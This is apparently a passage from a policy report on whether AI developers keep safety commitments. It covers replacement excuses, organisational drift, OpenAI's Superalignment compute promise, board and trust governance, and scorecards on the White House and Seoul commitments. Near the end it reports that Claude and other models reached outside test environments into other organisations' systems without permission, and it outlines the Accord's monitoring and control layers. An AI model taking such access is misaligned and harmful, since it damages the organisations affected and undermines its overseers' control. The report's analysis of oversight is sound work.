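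Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a pattern that would fit licensing. In each of ten rounds, people chose between taking money and having the experimenters pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. About 60 percent were inconsistent across rounds. In their most generous round, 42 percent of these people would have given up the surgery for 10 Swiss francs or less, and in their least generous round 89 percent would have. But people who wavered at random would also have more and less generous rounds, and average behaviour stayed stable over time. Licensing is probably too uncertain to carry much weight in judging a developer's promise.

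### "If we don't, someone worse will"

A developer tempted to break a promise can also argue that if it held back, a less careful rival would take its place. Mission-driven companies give the same reason for staying at the frontier. Economists call this the replacement argument, and it can be correct.

Suppose a careful developer's model would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's model a 20 percent risk. If the careful developer drops out, the rival wins and the risk is 20 percent. If it stays, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and the overall risk is 17 percent, so it should stay. But if its presence makes both companies hurry, adding 4 percentage points to each model's risk, the overall risk rises to 21 percent and it should leave. The argument for staying also fails if the developer stays in the race by dropping the precautions that made it safer, because its model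 then carries a 20 percent risk too.

So the argument depends on how far rivals really would fill the gap. In Gan's model they filled only part of it.

Much of the experimental work on this argument began with Falk and Szech's 2013 paper, *Morals and Markets*. They offered people €10 to let a healthy young mouse be gassed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some of them. When people decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over €20 and the mouse died if they agreed, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

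Bartling and colleagues reproduced this gap with the leprosy operations, at 41 percent for people deciding alone and 75 percent for people in the market. But people in the market had ten chances to trade, while people deciding alone had only one chance. With one chance each, the figures were 42 percent in the market and 41 percent outside it. With ten each, they were 75 and 69 percent, which is not a significant difference. Repetition, rather than the market, seems to explain most of the original result. An AI developer also faces the same temptation repeatedly, with every new model, which is a reason not to infer too much from one kept promise.

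Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the replacement argument more directly. They assigned eight mice to each group of eight people. Each person could take €10, but if anyone did, all eight mice died. A person's choice therefore affected the mice only if the other seven all refused the money.

Someone who considers the deaths of eight mice as bad as losing €40 would refuse €10 to let them die if the decision were entirely hers. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other seven people will all refuse, refusing prevents an expected harm worth €4 and costs her €10, so she takes the money.

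In the groups, 58.6 percent of people took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of those deciding alone about one mouse. Every mouse in every group died, although about two-fifths of the participants had tried to save them. A version with donations to a children's cancer charity gave similar results, with 58.3 percent taking the money in groups and 39.7 percent alone. When people learned that their group had destroyed its donation and then chose again, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. In another version, people chose in turn and could see what earlier members had done. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too.

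Falk and colleagues also checked whether people had talked themselves into feeling powerless. They asked observers with nothing at stake to estimate how likely the other seven were to all refuse the money, and the observers' answers were about the same as the participants'. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance, which was close to zero. So the people who took the money had not exaggerated their powerlessness to excuse themselves. They were right that refusing would save nothing, but only because enough of the others had also taken the money. Developers in this position need a commitment to hold back if the others do, more than they need better intentions, because each would have more reason to hold back if it knew that the others would.

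Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found a larger effect in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* when they made traders fully replaceable. Each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When any trader could serve the whole market alone, 83 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. When each could trade only one unit, so that abstaining reduced the total, 16 percent tried to make such trades. Telling traders that more of the others were active made them more active, which is good evidence that believing they are replaceable causes the behaviour. The traders still considered the trades inappropriate.

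That last result seems to conflict with research on social norms. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that people didn't use the replacement excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) claimed only that their data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. A norm against releasing untested models may therefore help, but the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study broke a norm they themselves accepted.

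The excuse may also weaken the norm. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which people could gain money by causing carbon emissions. When they could say that someone else would consume the product anyway, they made more selfish choices and thought such choices were more common and more acceptable. An even stronger excuse was that the product would otherwise go to waste. A developer that has already spent heavily on training a model could easily make that argument for releasing it.

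Politicians and executives make the replacement argument too. When British members of parliament wanted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take over the sales. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses, said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but added that this didn't excuse him. Falk and colleagues quote both men. Johnson's version is harder to dismiss because he claimed both that Britain would certainly be replaced and that its replacement would be worse.

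One sign that could show whether a developer is using the argument soundly or as an excuse is how specific its claim is. A developer that names the rival and estimates when that rival will release a comparable model has made a claim that can turn out wrong. A long delay may achieve little if the rival is six weeks behind, but a developer with a year's lead has time to finish a two-month test.

Outsiders can also compare the developer's beliefs with those of people who have nothing to gain, as Falk and colleagues did with their observers. Independent forecasters could estimate how soon a rival would match an unreleased model. If the developer consistently expects rivals to catch up sooner than the forecasters do, and the rivals then catch up later than it predicted, its belief is probably self-serving.

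A developer that sincerely fears a careless rival should want a rule that binds them both, and should be willing to promise restraint if the rival does the same. Opposing one bill proves little, since the bill may be badly written, but a developer that rejects every rule covering its rivals is hard to believe when it blames them. It should also use any lead it gains to make its models safer. If several developers each claim to be the careful one, at most one of them can be right.

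### The most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous release can happen even if every developer is honest and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several actors can alone take a step that affects everyone, and must estimate whether it would do more good than harm. The actor with the most favourable estimate goes ahead, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too favourable.

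For example, five developers could each release a model whose true value to the world is −1. Each makes an independent estimate that is right on average but has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. Any one developer has about a 16 percent chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of the five makes it is

$$1 - 0.84^5 \approx 0.58.$$

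With ten developers, the chance is about 82 percent. If the group of five instead released the model only when a majority favoured it, the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

Real developers read much of the same research, so their errors overlap and the curse is weaker than in this example. But shared errors also mean that all five may be wrong together, and a majority vote won't help. A developer can partly correct for the curse by treating its rivals' caution as evidence. If four capable companies have seen similar test results and held back, the fifth should ask what they noticed before assuming they are timid. This is the opposite of the replacement argument, in which a rival's likely release is a reason to go ahead.

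### Do these findings apply to AI companies?

Critics of AI companies have biases too. A campaigner who has spent years warning about AI may read an ambiguous test result as alarming for much the same reason that a product manager reads it as reassuring. The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. If any one of several bodies could block a useful model, the most pessimistic of them would decide whether it was released. Developers and critics may also disagree without either being biased, since people who worry less about AI are more likely to build it.

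A biased judgement may still be correct. In the repeat experiment by Moore and colleagues, a quarter of the advisers' valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure despite the pressure of their role. A developer's motive to call its model safe is a reason to have someone without that motive look at the same results, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

None of these experiments involved AI executives or safety staff, so applying the results to a decision about a frontier model is an inference. Most of the participants were students or members of the public playing for small sums. The auditors are the closest comparison, and they were biased, but much less so than the amateur advisers. Larger stakes might make an executive more careful or strengthen the temptation. Executives also rarely decide alone. Colleagues can point out a convenient mistake, but they may not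 notice it if they are all working towards the same launch.

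## Why do organisations drift from their promises, and can internal governance stop it?

A company can drift from a promise without anyone choosing to break it. Sociologists have studied how this happens in schools, hospitals and NASA. Several frontier developers have tried to guard against it by giving trustees, board committees or a non-profit some power over managers.

### Policies that exist mainly on paper

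In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does day to day. They argued that organisations often adopt a policy because governments, customers or professional bodies expect one, whether or not it helps with the work. If the policy gets in the way, managers keep it for outsiders to see and let staff carry on as before. Managers also tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap.

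In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to a less obvious kind of decoupling, in which staff follow a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. A developer could run every test in its safety framework and still learn almost nothing about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Bromley and Powell thought this was becoming more common because outsiders increasingly ask organisations to prove that they follow their policies. Those demands make a policy harder to ignore, but they also encourage activities that are easy to count. Responsible Care's outside audits had this weakness because they certified procedures rather than emissions.

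### How a warning becomes normal

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that NASA's managers had followed the agency's procedures for judging risk and had not knowingly taken undue risks with the crew's lives. She found that their judgements had changed what counted as safe over several years, and called this the normalisation of deviance.

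The engineers who designed the joint expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found damage. They investigated, decided that enough rubber remained for a comfortable safety margin, and approved more flights. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment.

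The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had been made to show that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that a launch was safe.

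An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its safety framework requires safeguards that block 99 percent of requests for help with weapons. The safeguards on its next model block 98 percent, and the company releases it because the shortfall is small. The safeguards on the two models after that block 96 and 92 percent. Each result is close to the last one, but the safeguards now fail eight times as often as the framework allows. The lack of a disaster so far is weak reassurance. Even if each of the three releases carried a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe, there would be a 94 percent chance that none of them caused one. The company would notice the drift much sooner if it compared every result with the original 99 percent.

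### Shared responsibility and departing staff

People also do less when they share responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before it ended, 85 percent of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

Adding reviewers can make a safety review worse if each one relaxes because the others are also checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 90 percent of serious problems, but each of three reviewers sharing the job independently finds only 40 percent. Together, the three find about 78 percent. A company can avoid this by making one named person accountable for each decision.

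The people who object most may also leave. Imagine a company of 100 people, 40 of whom think it takes too many risks. Each year 30 percent of the people with that worry leave, compared with 10 percent of everyone else, and only a fifth of the replacements share the worry. After three years, even though nobody has changed their mind, only about 21 of the 100 think the company takes too many risks.

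By August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of AGI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost trust in the company's leaders, though some of the others may have had better offers. Anthropic's seven founders had left OpenAI in 2020. Exits like theirs can help the industry by creating a more careful rival, but they leave fewer people at the original company to argue for keeping its promises.

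### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to find a way for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, which comes from scarce and expensive chips.

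The promise had a percentage and a deadline, which is more than most safety promises have, but it was vague about when the compute would be spent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the promise, it had to spend 20 units on the problem by July 2027. It could spend 5 a year, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the last. One of Kahn's (2024) sources for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said the team never learned which OpenAI meant. The promised amount would also shrink relative to OpenAI's total compute as the company grew. If OpenAI could use 100 units in the first year and doubled its supply every year, 5 units would be 5 percent of the total at first and about 0.6 percent by the fourth year.

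About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI gave it a much smaller allocation, which was reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

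None of these sources described a decision to break the promise. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Each refusal dealt with one request, so nobody had to decide what would happen to the four-year commitment.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into broader research.

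Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI had promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a particular team, and expected many teams to contribute, so in principle it had until July 2027 to deliver. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But if OpenAI meant to deliver, it probably would not have kept refusing chips to its main team on the problem unless it had another plan for using them, and it announced no such plan at the time.

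In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This commitment covers a much wider range of work than the original promise, although it sounds similar. For example, making a current chatbot refuse harmful requests counts as a safety effort, but OpenAI would need to do that anyway to sell the product.

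### The board that dismissed its chief executive

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman. One disagreed and said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, and without Sutskever the team had nobody senior enough to win arguments about compute.

On paper, that board had about as much power as an internal safety body could have. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it did so, for a lack of "consistent candor" with the board, as Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounts.

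Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, pressed the board to reverse Altman's dismissal, according to the London Review of Books' *Alignment Problems*. When talks with Altman failed, the companies announced that he and several colleagues would join Microsoft. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a protest letter, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and many were ready to follow him. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

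The board had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, but it couldn't make anyone stay. A board that wants to stop a popular chief executive needs the support of enough staff, and probably of whoever supplies the computing power.

However, this was an imperfect test of a safety promise. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The board also gave staff very little explanation. A board that could show staff a frightening test result might keep the support of many more of them.

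A board would first need to see the test result. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had trouble supervising the company even before they lost the dispute over who should run it.

### Public benefit corporations

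OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Musk offered far more than the company was worth, so its directors had a duty to sell even if they thought he would run it badly for the public. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

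Public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes it easier for a board to hold back a profitable model, but rarely forces it to. The directors decide how to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public's, and a court will usually defer to them if they were informed and had no personal interest in the decision. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so members of the public whom a model might harm depend on investors to enforce it.

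A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Musk founded xAI as a PBC, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing the change.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic thought public benefit corporation status was not enough, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, at first one out of five and later a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to work through the board.

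The trust has used its power to elect directors. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty by 7 October 2026. That left three directors on each side, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

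Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 and opened 34 percent above their initial price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Under the structure in its stock market filing, as La Nación describes it, the seven seats on its board divide like this:

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
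| 3 | Other stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

If the trustees concluded that the founders had abandoned safety, they could replace their own three directors, but the three the founders elected would probably support the founders. The seventh director would then have the deciding vote, and the trust couldn't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

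One founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, which a stock exchange rule allows. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's influence over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. So the trust's formal power has helped a founder gain a say over how the trust uses that power.

Stockholders may also be able to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything they disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later analysis, found nothing in that document that would let the company strip the trust of its power while the trust's special share exists. Loops reached a similar conclusion about the 2026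 version of the certificate, and presumes that the trust agreement lets a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how large that majority must be.

The founders' votes protect Anthropic from outside investors who might want faster releases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), ordinary stockholders can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the founders keep their control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. But the founders' votes protect the company's promises only as long as the founders want to keep them. The trust doesn't guarantee that a safety policy will stay the same either, since Anthropic rewrote its RSP while the trust existed.

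Suppliers can also exert financial pressure, even without voting rights. Anthropic has agreed to pay roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, some of it over ten years, under contracts it can't cancel. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If it held back a model for six months, it would still owe those payments. Employees who own shares can now also see daily how a delay affects their savings, which could make it harder for the trust to win their support against the founders if it ever needed it.

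In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the stock market listing to put more pressure on this structure. No public dispute between the trust and the founders has yet tested it.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation therefore has a clearer right to replace the whole board than Anthropic's trust does.

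The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't sit on the company's board, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

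However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so most of the people who had to judge the company's conduct had already approved it. It is also hard for outsiders to tell how active the committee is. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. That confidentiality may, however, encourage staff to speak openly to the committee.

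Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. In October 2026, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both. The White House Accord also calls for a board committee, so more companies will probably set one up.

### Which kinds of accountability improve judgement

Answering to a committee can make staff think harder about a risk, or only make them better at defending what they already wanted to do. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the relevant research in 1999 and found that accountability reduces bias only under specific conditions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". Before they decide, people need to know that they will have to explain themselves. They also need to respect the audience, not know what it wants to hear, and feel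 no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment on how people respond when these conditions do and don't hold. People who know the audience's views and haven't committed themselves tend to move towards those views, because that takes the least effort. People who don't know them try to anticipate objections, which makes them more self-critical. Those who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments for their position.

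*Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which professionals from advertising agencies reviewed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Suppose a safety team reports to a chief executive who has already announced a launch date. The team knows the executive wants to launch on time and may lean towards approval without noticing. If a review committee sees the results only after the team has recommended a release, the team will spend the meeting defending its recommendation. The committee should instead question the team about its methods before the tests begin, without revealing its view of the launch. It should also judge the quality of the team's work as well as the outcome, since even a reckless release usually ends without a disaster.

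None of this guarantees that a company will act on what the team finds. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes choices about how to hold intelligence analysts accountable, such as whether they should answer to superiors or to peers. It treats these choices as trade-offs, with important questions still open.

### Whistleblowers and employee pressure

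Employees often know about a broken promise long before a board or a journalist does. Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision on shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. The company released former employees from the agreements. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously partly because they feared losing their shares.

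In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. Refusing chips to the Superalignment team, for example, did not break any law.

California narrowed that gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report that the company has failed to do so. These companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. An employee could therefore safely report that the company skipped a test its framework requires. The law would help much less if the company first removed the test from the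 framework.

Employees have another source of power, because a frontier developer would struggle to replace its best researchers. Google's staff used this power in the Project Maven protests, and OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. So employee pressure supports a safety promise only if enough employees care more about the promise than about the product, their colleagues or their shares. This becomes less likely as worried staff leave.

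The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was a more recent public attempt by employees to influence their companies. Such letters show worried staff how many colleagues agree with them, which makes objecting less risky. Managers can still thank the signatories and carry on as before, unless they think enough signatories would stop work or leave.

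## Have AI companies kept their promises to governments?

Employees can see much of what their company does, but governments and the public mostly have to judge its promises from what it publishes, which is often very little. Outside researchers have still scored developers on the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. The first deadlines under the White House Accord fall on 31 December 2026.

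### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check, scoring all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence that each company met the indicators in its safety policies, technical reports, blog posts and similar documents up to 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company largely controlled its own score. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on an answer.

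The average company scored 52 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple did worst, with four (13 percent). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
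| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The overall average slightly overstates how well companies kept their commitments. Companies that made no sound or image models got full scores for marking AI-generated content, because they had nothing to mark. Without that commitment, the average would be about 47 percent.

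The low score for red-teaming is more worrying, because testing models before release was the first thing the companies promised. Seven companies had published evidence of testing by their own staff, and eight had published evidence of testing by outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of tests that covered every danger named in the commitment.

Companies were also selective about what they reported. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. A company gains little by publishing a test that makes its model look dangerous.

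The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5 percent. Six of the July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent, so signing early probably didn't cause the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July signatories' businesses better.

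### The missing evidence on model weights

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the part of an AI system that a thief would most want. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of three measures: secure storage, a programme for detecting insiders who might steal the weights, and limits on which staff could access them. They found evidence of two measures each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, one each at Amazon and Google, and none at the other 11 companies.

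The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but a table in one version gives 23 percent. The table shows Palantir, a data analysis company, meeting all three indicators, while the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. Without Palantir's points, the companies earned 8 out of a possible 48, or 17 percent. If those points are counted, the September group's average is 44.6 percent and the overall average is 53 percent, so the main findings hardly change.

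A zero doesn't necessarily mean a company's security is poor. Companies may keep their precautions secret to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories barely develop models. If six of the 11 companies with a zero had all three protections but hadn't disclosed them, the true figure would be 26 out of 48, or 54 percent. Wang and colleagues think companies could safely disclose more than they do, because for each of the three protections at least one company had already published evidence.

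A government that relied on this promise therefore couldn't tell from public documents whether most of the companies had kept it. It might learn more in private, but only if the companies agreed to share more, because the 2023 text gave officials no way to check.

### Why a high score can mislead too

Some companies may have scored better than they deserved, because the 2023 commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

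A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported similar problems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme by then, or the scorers may have read the promise more generously than Stein-Perlman did.

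The promise to red-team models also set no minimum length or standard for the tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI rushed GPT-4o through its internal tests in a week, and a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI could still say it had tested the model, and a yes-or-no indicator would count that week the same as two months of careful work.

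Companies can be even more generous when they assess their own compliance. Meta said it had met its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims.

None of these scores measures whether the pledges changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recorded only whether there was evidence of the promised work, not whether it began before the pledge. OpenAI could therefore have scored 83 percent because the White House got it to change a great deal, or because it had promised what it was already going to do.

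Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Each promise should have a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- Governments should fit promises to each company or to its role in the industry, so that a company with no models doesn't promise to guard model weights.
- Companies should report publicly on what they have done about each promise.

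It looks feasible to tailor commitments to each company and to have companies report what they have done to meet them. In 2024 the White House gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of commitments on sexual images, because they run different kinds of platform. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. The page makes the company's claims much easier to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

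### The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. At least half of the 16 signatories had one by the February 2025 deadline, counting five new frameworks that Wildeford found at the Paris summit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade companies on their safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The resulting *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the signatories. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

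| Seoul signatory | Published a framework? | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

xAI published a framework, but its grade for it was only one step above that of Z.ai, which had none. The index mainly criticizes xAI for having no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about whether to deploy the model. If that is right, xAI kept the promise to publish a framework, but the framework lacked its most important part, a way to stop a model whose risks are too high.

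The higher-rated frameworks also have gaps. The panel wanted Anthropic to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

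The improvements can't all be attributed to the Seoul commitments. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and they might have done so without the Seoul summit.

The grades deserve some caution because they reflect the panel's view of what a company ought to do, which goes well beyond what companies promised in Seoul. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could keep every promise it had made to a government and still do badly on that indicator. The institute also keeps individual panel members' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the members disagreed.

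Some of the evidence also comes from the companies. The index lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answers to a survey. xAI and Mistral didn't return the survey, so they may not have received credit for work they do in private.

Even so, the index and the study by Wang and colleagues produced mostly the same ranking. They used different methods about 18 months apart, and both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. The same three companies also filed substantive reports under a voluntary G7 scheme that began in 2025, while Meta, xAI and Mistral filed nothing. The differences between companies are probably real, although all three comparisons favour companies that publish a lot.

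The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in both December 2025 and the following summer. Four had a lower overall grade by the summer, and only Meta had a higher one.

A high score for sharing information doesn't guarantee that a company will report serious incidents. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its commitment to share information, partly because it had agreed to give a US government institute access to its models. In 2026, however, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. This didn't break its promise, because the 2023 text committed companies only to "work toward" sharing information with governments and each other. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

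### What the White House Accord requires

The Accord of September 2026 is mainly about whether a company's safety controls work. It followed several incidents in which AI models reached outside their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

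The six signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the monitoring.
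4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

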